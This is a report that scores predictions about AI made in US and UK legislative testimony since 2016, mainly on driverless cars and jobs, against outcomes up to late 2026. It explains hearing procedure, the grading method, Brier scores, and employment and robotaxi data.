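# AI predictions in legislative testimony, 2016 to 2026, scored against what happened

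## What witnesses predict, and how a prediction can be scored

Legislative testimony is what a witness tells a legislative committee in a written statement, aloud at a hearing, or in written answers afterwards. Since 2016, committees in the United States, the United Kingdom and elsewhere have taken testimony about artificial intelligence (AI) from company leaders, academics and campaigners. Many of these witnesses predicted what AI would be able to do, roughly when, and what might go wrong. Enough time has passed to compare a good number of those predictions with events up to December 2026. Scoring them fairly takes some care because witnesses rarely word their predictions in a way that is easy to mark right or wrong.

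### How hearings work

Nobody can testify before a committee of the US Congress without an invitation. Committee staff look for candidates and often interview them first, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), a guide by Congress's nonpartisan research staff. Committees generally try to hear a range of views, but they may invite only people who hold a particular one. They may also include a celebrity to attract media coverage. Senate rules let the minority party call its own witnesses on at least one day of hearings, though it rarely invokes the rule formally because the two parties usually agree on the list. The witnesses whose forecasts are on record are therefore not a random sample of experts, since politicians chose them, sometimes knowing roughly what they would say.

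A witness before a House committee normally files a written statement, often 24 to 48 hours ahead, and then gives a short oral summary. Each member may then question each witness for five minutes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2015), the printed record may also include written replies to follow-up questions. A witness can therefore make the same forecast three times, in the statement, the oral summary and a later written reply, with a different degree of caution each time. House committees usually publish their transcripts, though no rule strictly requires it. Senate committees must release a transcript or a recording of any public meeting, as *Senate Committee Hearings* (Heitshusen, 2017) explains.

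In the British House of Commons, select committees are cross-party groups of MPs that each examine a field of policy. A committee publishes a call for written evidence, which anyone may answer, and then decides whom to question in person, often choosing from the people who wrote in. Under the House of Commons' *Guidance for giving written or oral evidence* (2022), witnesses bring no slides, and most committees prefer to skip opening statements and go straight to questions. Spoken forecasts in Westminster are therefore more likely than those in Washington to be answers to MPs' questions, because forecasts in Washington often come from a text the witness prepared.

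A witness in either place faces no legal risk for being wrong about the future. The main American law on false statements covers congressional investigations and reviews, applies whether or not the witness is under oath, and carries up to five years in prison. But the Congressional Research Service's *False Statements and Perjury* (2024) explains that prosecutors must show that the witness knew the statement was false, or deliberately avoided finding out, and intended to deceive. A witness who sincerely expects something to happen in five years cannot know that it won't. Perjury requires wilful falsehood and an oath, which most House committees rarely administer. The courts' usual wording, quoted by the Congressional Research Service (2014), excludes testimony that results from "confusion, mistake, or faulty memory".

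British practice is similar. A witness who misleads a committee commits a contempt of the House only if they do so knowingly. According to UK Parliament's *Contempt and select committees* (2012), the House decides whether someone has committed a contempt and what the punishment should be. Parliamentary privilege otherwise protects what witnesses say from civil and criminal proceedings.

Legislatures are surely right not to punish witnesses for bad forecasts, since few people would offer one if they did. A side effect is that the forecasts seem to go unchecked. The official guides describe how committees find witnesses, hear them and print their testimony, but they don't mention anyone later checking whether the forecasts came true.

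### Sorting the witnesses

We sort witnesses into three groups to compare how accurately they forecast. A company witness is a founder, executive or employee who speaks for a firm or laboratory that builds or sells AI. A company witness who helps run an AI laboratory is also a lab leader. An academic witness appears under a university or public research post. An advocate speaks for a campaign, a civil society group or a policy nonprofit, or as a former employee raising concerns. We assign each witness to a group by the affiliation on the committee's witness list, not by past jobs, funding or tone.

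A joint hearing of two House Science Committee subcommittees on June 26, 2018, shows how the witness groups work. The official transcript, the committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), includes testimony from four witnesses. Jaime Carbonell of Carnegie Mellon University is an academic witness. A medical emergency kept him away, but his written statement and later answers are in the record and count as testimony. Greg Brockman, co-founder and chief technology officer of OpenAI, is both a company witness and a lab leader. The chairwoman introduced OpenAI as a nonprofit, but the company group includes any laboratory that builds AI. Tim Persons, chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, belongs to none of the three groups because they exclude government officials.

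Fei-Fei Li is hard to classify because she could plausibly belong to any of the three groups. The witness list has her as chairperson and co-founder of AI4ALL, a nonprofit that introduces high-school students from under-represented groups to AI research. But the chairwoman, Barbara Comstock, told members that Li was also a professor at Stanford, the director of Stanford's AI laboratory and, since 2017, chief scientist of AI and machine learning at Google Cloud. Under the rule, Li is an advocate. That fits how she presented herself, since she told members she was there for AI4ALL, and her written statement, *House Science Committee Testimony*, was on the nonprofit's letterhead.

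The result is somewhat uncomfortable, because Google had a commercial interest in how Congress saw AI, and Li's knowledge of the technology came from research, not campaigning. But the alternatives look worse. To sort witnesses by their "real" allegiance, a scorer would have to guess at motives while already knowing the outcomes, and could easily decide that Li was an academic if her forecasts held up and a Google executive if they didn't. The witness list was fixed before the outcomes were known, and any reader can look it up. Congress draws a similar line on the U.S. House of Representatives' *Truth in Testimony Disclosure Form* (2021), where each witness ticks either "Self" or "Organization".

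The rule classifies witnesses by whom they were speaking for, which may differ from what they knew or stood to gain. Witnesses before a Commons committee tell the staff how they would like their job title to appear, so someone with two posts can to some extent choose a group. When groups are small, moving one person like Li can also change the result of a close comparison, which is reason enough to put little trust in small differences between groups.

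### From a sentence to a verdict

A checkable forecast is a statement about the future specific enough that two informed people would agree on whether it came true. Finding such a forecast in a transcript and scoring it takes five steps.

1. Copy the exact words from the official transcript or the written statement, along with who spoke and when. A press report will do only where no official text exists. It matters who spoke: the 2018 hearing contains a beautifully specific claim that AI would generate 2.3 million jobs by 2020, but it came from a congressman, Marc Veasey, who was citing the research firm Gartner. Veasey was not a witness, so the claim is not testimony.
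2. Separate forecasts from advice and hopes. Brockman's main recommendation in 2018 was that policymakers should start measuring progress in AI. That is advice. Li's closing wish for an impact on the world that "we'll be proud of" is a hope. Neither can turn out true or false.
3. Fix the deadline, which is the date by which the forecast says something will happen, and the resolution criterion, which is the observation that would settle the matter. Do this before looking at what happened. Where a witness defined a term, use that definition. Brockman, for example, defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and a forecast of his about AGI has to meet that test and no looser one.
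4. Find the outcome, preferably in evidence from somebody other than the witness.
5. Give a verdict.

Each forecast gets one of five verdicts. It is "borne out" if what the witness described happened by the deadline, "partly borne out" if only some of it happened or it happened in a clearly weaker form, and "not borne out" if it didn't happen. A forecast is "not yet due" if its deadline is after December 2026. It is "not checkable" if no observation could settle it, usually because the witness gave no usable date or used words too vague to test.

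A prediction is hard to score when its target is vague. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) asked experts which questions about AI forecasting most needed research, and checking past forecasts ranked among the highest priorities. The paper notes that a forecast generally needs a well-specified, unambiguous target to be worth much, and gives chess as a good example. In a 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the world's best player in 1997. Most people who forecast AI instead predicted something like "machine intelligence", which has no agreed measure. The paper tentatively suggests that this is why their forecasts did so badly.

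Even with careful steps, a score depends a good deal on who does the grading. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has claimed that 86% of his predictions were accurate, and an article repeating the claim pointed to a list of them on Wikipedia. Dan Luu, who graded the records of a number of well-known futurists, went through the same list and arrived at 7%. The grader's strictness alone can also change a score. Luu gives the programmer Steve Yegge four and a half out of nine for a set of 2004 predictions taken exactly as written, but seven or eight with credit for being broadly right about the direction.

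No procedure removes this problem, but a scorer can print the witness's words, the criterion and the evidence next to each verdict, so that readers who would have marked it differently can see exactly where they disagree. The verdicts in the following sections are based on the exact wording of each prediction, and getting the direction right is not enough for a "borne out".

### The sample and its gaps

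Nobody appears to have compiled a full list of AI forecasts in testimony, so this report scores a sample, and the verdicts are its own. The forecasts come from public hearings and inquiries since 2016, and are worded as in official transcripts or written statements wherever these exist. The sample favours forecasts that name a date or a quantity, because they can be scored, and prominent hearings, because their records are the easiest to find.

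That leaves out what witnesses tell legislators and their staff in private, as well as hearings that never get a published transcript. The British system accepts written evidence from anyone, and members of the public submit more than a small sample can represent. In the plain-text transcript of the 2018 hearing, a notice that graphics are unavailable replaces each witness's prepared statement, so a word search of that file finds only what people said aloud.

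These gaps probably bias the sample toward bold forecasts from famous people, which attract attention and are easier to find years later than cautious remarks by little-known professors. The sample will make testimony as a whole look less accurate than it was if bold forecasts fail more often, and more accurate if people mostly remember the forecasts that came true. In either case, if half the forecasts in the sample came true, that would not mean half of all forecasts in testimony did.

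### How Arb scored three science-fiction writers

The closest precedent for this kind of scoring is a 2022 review by the research firm Arb of predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, three leading science-fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the foundation Open Philanthropy, had asked for the review. He believed that AI could make this the most important century in history, and a common reply was that people who forecast the distant future are always wrong. *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* explains that he wanted people who had thought about technology but were not famous for having been right. He chose these three because he vaguely remembered them being called the "Big Three", and he did not look for better or worse candidates.

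Arb gathered 475 files, about a third of the three writers' nonfiction, and left out their fiction. Its staff found predictions by text search and by hand, and contractors helped to score them. For each prediction, they recorded how many years ahead the predicted date was, using the author's average where no date was given. They marked the prediction correct, incorrect or ambiguous, and noted whether it concerned what technology could do, its effect on the economy, or its effect on culture. They also rated its difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). Arb offered critics five dollars for each spreadsheet cell they persuaded it to change.

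The results below are for predictions with a horizon of at least 30 years. The percentages exclude ambiguous cases, and "difficult" means a rating of 4 or 5.

| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Share correct | Share correct, technology only | Share correct, difficult only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 73% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 51% | 58% |
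| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 41% | 6% |

Karnofsky considers Asimov's record respectable, Clarke's fairly solid and Heinlein's bad. He admits that there is no benchmark for a good record, and that he didn't always agree with the marks.

The table's ambiguous column matters for testimony. If Asimov's 14 ambiguous predictions counted as misses, his share of correct predictions would fall from 44% to 35%, so partial successes should have their own category and stay in the total. Difficulty matters too. Heinlein's overall figure is poor but not hopeless, yet he got only one of his 17 difficult predictions right. Many of his successes were safe bets, such as the prediction that nobody would travel in time. A witness can also score well by forecasting that an obvious trend will continue. In Luu's account, the economist Bryan Caplan has won 23 of 23 public bets about the future, largely by taking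 the safe side against people with wild opinions. That takes good judgement, but it would not help a legislator who wants early warning of a big change.

Two scorers can use the same rubric and still disagree about a prediction. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Jonny Spicer had an OpenAI model find and score the predictions in one of Asimov's newspaper articles, using Arb's scale of two points for right, one for ambiguous and zero for wrong. The model and Arb gave the same score to seven of the ten predictions they both found. Spicer thinks a better prompt would close much of the gap. The model also missed four predictions that Arb had found. This is only one short article, but it gives some idea of how much another scorer might disagree with any set of verdicts, including those on testimony.

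### What a probability adds

Arb recorded whether predictions came true and did not try to judge how confident the writers were. For testimony that is a real loss. A legislator deciding whether to prepare for something needs to know if the witness thinks it has one chance in twenty or nineteen. The standard way to score stated confidence is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened:

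$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of forecasts, $p_i$ is the probability the forecaster gave to event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and one who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

Suppose a witness warns of a "substantial risk" that something will happen within three years, and it does. The witness's score depends on the probability a reader assigns to "substantial". If one reader takes it to mean 20%, because a 20% chance of disaster is a lot, the score is $(0.2-1)^2 = 0.64$, far worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. If another reader takes it to mean 70%, the score is $(0.7-1)^2 = 0.09$, which is excellent. If the event doesn't happen, the 20% reading scores better, at 0.04 compared with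 0.49 for the 70% reading.

One might hope to escape by picking some reasonable middle figure for each phrase. That defeats the purpose of the score, which works because it rewards people for stating what they really believe. If an event has a true probability $q$ and the forecaster says $p$, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The last term comes from chance, and no forecaster can reduce it. The term $(p-q)^2$ is zero only when the forecaster gives the true probability. But if the scorer chose $p$ based on the forecaster's words, then $(p-q)^2$ measures how the scorer interpreted those words.

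When a prediction comes without a stated probability, its score depends on how confident a reader assumes the forecaster was. Judges rated about 45% of the predictions in *The Year 2000*, an old book of forecasts by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, as accurate. According to Karnofsky, the researcher Luke Muehlhauser concluded that the pair were grossly overconfident, because he interpreted them as 90 to 95% sure of what they wrote. At 95% confidence, a 45% success rate gives a Brier score of about 0.50. At 50% confidence, the same predictions would score 0.25, and the pair would be only slightly overconfident. Karnofsky prefers to treat overconfidence and usefulness as separate questions, because forecasters like these may have been too sure of themselves and still have had something useful to say.

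Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If a witness is well calibrated, things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Calibration in this strict sense can be measured only for witnesses who gave probabilities. For a witness who said "likely" or "substantial", a scorer can report only whether the thing happened. Spicer likewise calls a Brier score inappropriate for predictions like Asimov's, but still finds rougher marks informative.

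Even when a witness gives a numerical probability, a single forecast provides almost no evidence of calibration, because a 70% forecast is compatible with the event happening or not happening. Ten forecasts are still weak evidence, since a perfectly calibrated witness who made ten independent 70% forecasts would see between five and nine come true about 92% of the time. Few people testify often enough to build a record that could distinguish good calibration from luck.

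### Warnings, abilities and "could"

A witness may warn that harm will follow without new safeguards, and the harm may then not occur because people adopted them. Marking that forecast "not borne out" would penalise the witness for a useful warning, while marking it "borne out" would credit an untested claim. It is sensible to check whether legislators, companies or others did something after the warning that could plausibly have prevented the harm in time. If they did, the forecast is "not checkable". If they did not and the deadline has passed, it is "not borne out". This requires judgement, because someone nearly always does something after a warning, even if only publishing a set of principles, and a witness whose warning was wrong has an incentive to claim that this prevented the harm.

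Some warnings are worded in a way that makes them hard to prove wrong. Li told the 2018 hearing that AI would make life better with proper guidance and would widen the gap between rich and poor without it. Without a test for "proper" guidance, either outcome would be consistent with that prediction.

Company witnesses can help make their own forecasts come true. When a lab leader tells a committee that AI will soon manage some task, people at the lab may already be working on it. If such a forecast is correct, it shows that the witness knew the company's plans and could judge whether they would work. This is useful to a legislator, but it isn't evidence that the witness can predict what the rest of society will do.

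This is one reason to separate forecasts of a capability from forecasts of an event. A witness who predicts that AI will be able to imitate a senator's voice, and that imitated voices will swing an election, can be right about the first and wrong about the second. A single demonstration settles the first prediction. For the second to come true, someone has to make the imitation, and voters have to hear it and believe it. Scoring it also requires evidence about why they voted as they did, which may not exist.

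In Arb's figures, all three writers did better on what technology could do than on how it would affect the economy and culture. Asimov was right on 73% of his pure technology predictions but only 32% of the rest (12 of 37). The rates were 51% and 40% for Clarke, and 41% and 19% for Heinlein. Some of these numbers are small, and the categories may differ in difficulty. But if the pattern holds for testimony, witnesses who mostly forecast capabilities will look better than those who mostly forecast harms, even if the two groups are equally good at forecasting.

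Some witnesses say only that something "could" or "might" happen, or that they "cannot exclude" it. In 2018 Brockman raised the question of whether rapidly growing computing power and near-term improvements in algorithms would be enough to produce AGI. He said OpenAI did not know, but "we can't confidently rule it out". The remark would have looked prescient if AGI had arrived two years later, but no outcome could have proved it wrong, because he never said AGI would arrive, so it has to be scored "not checkable".

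Brockman's sentence may well have described exactly what OpenAI believed, and a legislator can reasonably prepare for something that well-informed people can't rule out. The problem arises when someone later counts such remarks as successes if the thing happens and forgets them if it doesn't. Luu found that many futurists built their reputations this way, by making many vague predictions and counting only the hits. A "could" becomes a forecast when the witness adds how likely the thing is, or says plainly that they expect it and by when.

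## From 2016: driverless cars and jobs

The US Senate's commerce committee held a hearing on self-driving cars on March 15, 2016. According to the committee's official notice, *Hands Off* (2016), senators wanted to hear about developers' progress, which "unnecessary hurdles" government should remove, and how the industry planned to win over consumers. Those were mostly questions for companies, and four of the five witnesses worked for companies. Chris Urmson ran Google's self-driving project, Mike Ableson led strategy at General Motors (GM), Glen De Vos was an engineering vice president at the parts maker Delphi, and Joseph Okpaku handled government relations for the ride-hailing firm Lyft. The fifth was Mary Cummings, a Duke University professor who studied how people interact with automated machines.

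The witnesses spent more time on past tests and the laws they wanted than on the future, so their long afternoon of testimony included only a few forecasts that can be checked.

### What the witnesses of 2016 expected

Google, the company closest to a driverless car, gave no release date. *Testimony of Dr. Chris Urmson* (Urmson, 2016) reported 1.4 million miles of automated driving, with test drivers aboard, and 17 minor crashes. Its only statement about the future was that Google would work with partners to release the cars "if the technology develops as we hope", which can't be checked. In a 2015 TED talk, Urmson had said his team was committed to making sure that his 11-year-old son would not be getting a driving licence in four and a half years. He left this out of his written testimony, though it was more an aim than a forecast.

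Urmson made one prediction, that if every state set its own rules, operating self-driving cars across state boundaries would be "an unworkable situation" that would hinder deployment. The House passed a national framework in 2017, but the Senate never voted on its own version. By 2025 Waymo, as Google's project is now called, was offering driverless rides in Arizona, California, Texas and Georgia under each state's rules. As a claim about running a service in several states, the prediction was not borne out, though the differing rules may well have slowed deployment. If "across state boundaries" means single trips from one state into another, the prediction could be called untested. Okpaku (2016), in *Testimony of Joseph Okpaku*, likewise named restrictive laws as the greatest potential obstacle. Some extra suspicion seems fair when a witness predicts trouble unless legislators do what the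 witness's employer is asking for.

GM's forecast was more specific. Ableson (2016), in *Statement to U.S. Senate Committee on Commerce, Science & Transportation*, wrote that Super Cruise, a system for hands-free highway driving, would debut in 2017 on the Cadillac CT6. The forecast was correct, but it was also very safe, since a carmaker knows its own product plans a year ahead.

Ableson went further in his spoken remarks. Korosec (2016) reported in *GM's First Self-Driving Cars Will Still Be Driven by Humans* that he expected GM's self-driving cars to appear in Lyft's service within a couple of years, at first with a driver in each. He declined to say when the drivers would go, because that depended on the technology and the regulators. The forecast was a serious one, since GM had invested $500 million in Lyft that January and had just spent more than $1 billion on the self-driving startup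 Cruise. It was not borne out, because GM's self-driving cars had not joined Lyft's network by 2018. Delphi, renamed Aptiv, did put about 30 self-driving BMWs with safety drivers on Lyft in Las Vegas in May 2018, but Ableson's forecast was about GM's cars. Cruise began carrying the public in San Francisco without drivers in 2022, but GM stopped funding the service in December 2024.

GM did better on the order of events. Ableson wrote that the next logical step toward public use would be controlled ride-sharing projects, because the manufacturer would own and control the fleet and passengers could try the technology without buying it. In September 2016 his colleague Hal Lenox told Washington State legislators to expect self-driving cars in ride-booking services first, according to Northwest News Network's *GM and Ford* (2016). That forecast was borne out. It was also useful to legislators,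 because a few company-owned fleets need different rules from a million privately owned cars. Okpaku made a narrower claim, that the fastest route to consumers was a network like Lyft's. That claim was partly borne out, since ride-hailing came first but Waymo built its early business on its own app.

*Testimony of Glen W. De Vos* (2016) describes a 2015 trip from San Francisco to New York in which Delphi's car drove itself 99% of the time. The route was 3,400 miles long, so if the remaining 1% applied to distance, a person drove about 34 miles. The whole trip took place in daylight with an engineer at the wheel. De Vos acknowledged that gaps remained, such as working out who goes first at a four-way stop when another driver nudges forward.

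He wrote that radio links between cars and with traffic lights could deliver important safety benefits "in the mid-term" and were "a necessity" for wide adoption of autonomous vehicles in the long term. Federal regulators proposed at the end of 2016 to require such radios in new cars, then withdrew the proposal in 2023. If ten years is a fair reading of "mid-term", the predicted safety benefits did not materialize. The claim about necessity has no date, so it can't be checked, though Waymo has grown a good deal without depending on radio links to other cars.

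### The academic on the panel

In *Hands Off*, Cummings (2016) supported research on self-driving cars but called them "absolutely not ready for widespread deployment". Lowy (2016) led with the phrase in her Associated Press report, *Self-driving cars are 'absolutely not' ready for deployment*. Cummings listed the problems: weather from drizzle to snow, a police officer's hand signals, hackers, false GPS signals, and a $60 laser device that could make a car detect objects that weren't there.

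"Not ready" describes driverless cars in March 2016, so it can't be scored as a forecast. The description holds up well, since Waymo didn't open a driverless service to the general public until more than four years later. Her statement that the cars would not be ready until companies replaced demonstrations with rigorous testing is closer to a forecast. It is not checkable, though, because people who disagree about whether the cars are ready will also disagree about whether the testing was rigorous.

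She made much firmer predictions about how people would behave. They would try to game the cars, for advantage or for fun, and they would get in the back seat while they thought the car was on "autopilot". Both predictions came true. California police arrested a man in 2021 for riding in the back of a Tesla with nobody at the wheel, and in 2023 activists in San Francisco found they could immobilise a robotaxi by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet. These were fairly safe predictions, though, because with so many people on the road, some were likely to behave foolishly.

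### A timetable in 2017

Witnesses offered more dates in 2017, while Congress was working on bills to speed up deployment. Company witnesses still dominated. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Industry Urges Congress to Act on Autonomous Vehicles* noted that Nidhi Kalra of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, was the only witness from outside the industry at a February House hearing that also included witnesses from GM, Volvo, Toyota and Lyft.

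Mitch Bainwol gave the fullest timetable, at the June 14, 2017 Senate Commerce Committee hearing published as *Paving the Way for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018). Bainwol ran the Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers, a trade association, and told senators he was testifying on behalf of carmakers, so he counts here as a company witness.

He used the engineers' scale of automation. At Level 3 the car drives itself in some conditions, such as a motorway traffic jam, but a person must take over when asked. A Level 4 car needs no human driver within a limited area or set of conditions. A Level 5 car can go anywhere a person could drive. (Urmson's "Level 4" in 2016 came from an older government scale, on which it meant a car that does all the driving, so the two men were not using the term in the same way.)

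Bainwol said Level 3 cars would go on sale "in about a year or so". The committee's chairman, John Thune, had ridden in a Level 3 Audi prototype the week before and said the company planned to release such a car in 2018. Audi never switched on the Level 3 feature for customers and gave up on it in 2020. American buyers could not get a Level 3 car until Mercedes-Benz offered one around the end of 2023, so Bainwol's forecast was not borne out.

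The committee had heard in 2016 why Level 3 might be a problem. Urmson cited a study in which drivers took up to 17 seconds to respond to an alert and take back control, and said that Google had decided in 2013 to build a car that never needed the driver to take over. Cummings attached to her testimony a paper about bored airline pilots, including a crew who overshot Minneapolis because they were talking and had opened their laptops. Neither witness predicted that Level 3 would arrive late, but their evidence gave senators good reason to doubt Bainwol's date.

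He said in his oral testimony that Level 4 would probably begin "before 2021", and wrote "around 2021" in his written statement. Both versions were correct, since Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020. He also thought sales of Level 4 and 5 cars to consumers were unlikely before 2025, and that forecast was correct too.

Bainwol also said that self-driving cars would not be a majority on the road for about three decades or ubiquitous until 2055. It is too early to score these forecasts, but simple arithmetic supports a long timeline. His written statement put the number of cars and light trucks in the United States at more than 260 million, and Americans buy roughly 16 million new ones a year. Even if every vehicle sold from now on drove itself, replacing the rest would take about 16 years at that rate. Bainwol started from how long cars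 last, and I suspect that is why his long-range dates look more sensible than most.

### Waymo in late 2026

Senator Thune opened the 2017 hearing by saying that manufacturers were increasingly confident that fully self-driving technology would be ready by 2021. His remark is not testimony, since he was a senator relaying the industry's view, but it shows how much a prediction's score can depend on the criterion.

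| What "self-driving" has to mean | By the end of 2021 | Waymo in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Carries the public somewhere with nobody at the wheel | Yes | Yes |
| Does so in several large cities | No | Yes |
| Carries the public on freeways as well as city streets | No | Started, then paused |
| Drives anywhere a person can | No | No |

The manufacturers' prediction came true a year early by the loosest test in the table, but by the strictest test it still hadn't come true five years after their date. Bainwol's forecasts are easier to score because he said which level he meant.

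Waymo now gives more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt and nothing was hit. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. By the end of the month it had issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

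The freeway incident closely resembles situations witnesses had discussed years earlier. Cummings had warned about cars that could not follow a police officer's gestures. At the 2017 hearing, Rob Csongor of the chipmaker NVIDIA told the Senate Commerce Committee that construction zones were among the complex situations a car must handle, and that AI could solve such problems. He gave no date, so his statement can't be checked, but the problem was not fully solved nine years later.

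On safety the evidence is much better than it was. Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 found 82% fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers. Cummings had told senators that, by RAND's reckoning, self-driving cars would need to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that they were as safe as people. The calculation is short. If the cars killed people at the human rate $r$, then about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the chance of covering $n$ miles without a death would be $e^{-rn}$. To be 95% confident that the true rate is lower, that chance must fall to 5%:

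$$e^{-rn} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 20}{r} \approx \frac{3.0}{1.09\times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

Google had driven 1.4 million miles in seven years. At that pace, the test would have taken more than 1,300 years. Waymo covered nearly the required distance within about ten years of the hearing, but it has not passed the test as stated because its cars have been in fatal crashes. In one crash, in January 2025, a speeding car hit stopped traffic in San Francisco that included an empty Waymo. The injury comparison is stronger evidence for now, since injuries are far more common than deaths and differences show up sooner. However, that comparison is Waymo's own analysis and covers only places where the company has chosen to drive.

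In written testimony in 2016, the advocacy group SAFE argued that fully autonomous vehicles could cut road accidents by 90%. A cut of that size no longer looks far-fetched for Waymo's own cars, but it is a long way off for the country as a whole. Americans drive more than three trillion miles a year, and all of Waymo's driverless miles up to June 2026 come to less than 0.01% of that.

### Jobs: the hearing of May 2016

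At a Joint Economic Committee hearing on May 25, 2016, Senator Gary Peters of Michigan connected driverless cars to jobs by pointing out how many Americans make their living by driving. The three witnesses in the committee's transcript, *The Transformative Impact of Robots and Automation* (2016), disagreed less than one might expect.

Andrew McAfee of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology testified that output and productivity had kept rising for years while job creation and the typical household's income had stalled. He said technology was one cause, because it was good at routine work, whether on an assembly line or in a payroll office. He expected the pressure on the middle class to continue and in some ways get worse. But he warned against planning for an economy without jobs, because the country was adding more than 150,000 a month and had not reached "peak jobs".

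Harry Holzer of Georgetown University, also an academic witness, was calmer. He said fears that machines would eliminate millions of jobs had always proved overblown, though new technology had cut the earnings of large groups of workers, especially those without much education. He argued that if machines were replacing people unusually fast, productivity growth should be speeding up and workers should be changing jobs more often, but both had slowed. He added that this might change in five, ten or twenty years. That prediction can't be checked because he said only that the change could happen.

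Adam Keiper, a fellow at the Ethics and Public Policy Center and so an advocate under the sorting rule, described three scenarios. Change might be slow enough for the economy to absorb, fast enough to cause severe disruption, or it might produce something utterly new and perhaps dangerous. This was a reasonable way to organise the subject, but the scenarios can't be checked because almost any outcome would fit one of them and he gave no probabilities.

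The most alarming number came from a committee member, Representative Carolyn Maloney, who mentioned a study that found nearly half of US jobs at risk from automation in the next couple of decades. She added that other studies had produced lower estimates. She was evidently referring to Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne's 2013 estimate of 47%. They estimated how many jobs machines could technically do, not how many would disappear.

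At a 2018 House Science Committee hearing, Congressman Marc Veasey cited a more optimistic Gartner forecast that AI would create 2.3 million jobs by 2020. He left out Gartner's forecast that AI would also eliminate 1.8 million jobs, which reduced the forecast net gain to half a million. Neither figure can be checked, because no official statistic counts the jobs that AI creates.

### Total employment

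McAfee's claim that jobs had not peaked is the easiest to score, and it was correct. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 144 million jobs on US payrolls in May 2016 and more than 158 million in 2025, despite heavy losses during the pandemic. Unemployment was below 5% at the end of 2025, about where it was at the time of the hearing. Holzer's calm about the total number of jobs also looks justified through 2025.

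McAfee's expectation about the middle class cannot be checked as a whole because it has no deadline and mixes several trends. Contrary to what he expected about income, the typical household's income rose strongly after inflation between 2016 and 2019, according to the Census Bureau. In 2024 it was about the same as in 2019.

The figures rule out the idea that automation had already begun to empty the labour market by 2025, but they don't show that AI had no effect on employment. Total employment depends on population, interest rates, immigration and much else, and a loss of a few hundred thousand jobs could easily go unnoticed in a total of 158 million.

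### Particular occupations

McAfee listed autonomous trucks among the reasons to expect larger changes. Yet the Bureau counted about 1.7 million drivers of heavy trucks in 2016 and about 2 million in 2023. Driverless trucks only began regular commercial runs on Texas highways in 2025. Holzer said robots would not be able to care for children and old people for "a long, long time". His prediction is too vague to score, but nothing has contradicted it so far.

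At the 2018 House hearing, the Government Accountability Office described call-centre and retail jobs as vulnerable. It gave no deadline and did not say how many jobs would go, so the claim cannot be checked. The Bureau counted about 4.4 million retail salespeople in 2018 and 3.7 million in 2023, but the pandemic and online shopping explain much of the fall. The number of customer service representatives, the category that covers most call-centre staff, barely changed from about 2.9 million. A legislator who had acted on the remark would have been right about retail jobs, though mostly for reasons other than AI, and at best early about call-centre jobs.

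Witnesses became more definite after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, though not about dates. Two forecasts made to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in May 2023 can't be checked. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4, the company's newest model, would entirely automate some jobs away and create much better ones, but "some jobs" is such a low bar that the forecast is of little use to a legislator. Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor, expected artificial general intelligence to replace a large fraction of jobs in the long run, without saying how long.

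Perhaps the best-known job forecast of 2025 was made outside testimony, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. That October, Senator Bernie Sanders's committee staff published an estimate that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade. They had produced it by asking ChatGPT to assess occupations. A committee seems to have little reason to give such a figure more weight than the one Veasey cited from Gartner.

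### Entry-level workers

The best evidence of an effect concerns young workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, who wrote *The Second Machine Age* with McAfee, studied records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, with Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen for *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI can do and tracked employment by age. In the first version of the paper, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13% relative to the least exposed after late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The comparison controls for shocks that hit a whole firm at once, so struggling companies hiring fewer people do not fully explain the decline.

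Other researchers found little effect on work. In *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), Martha Gimbel, Molly Kinder and colleagues compared how fast the mix of American occupations had changed since ChatGPT's release with how fast it changed over the same length of time after earlier technologies arrived. They found no discernible disruption. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours.

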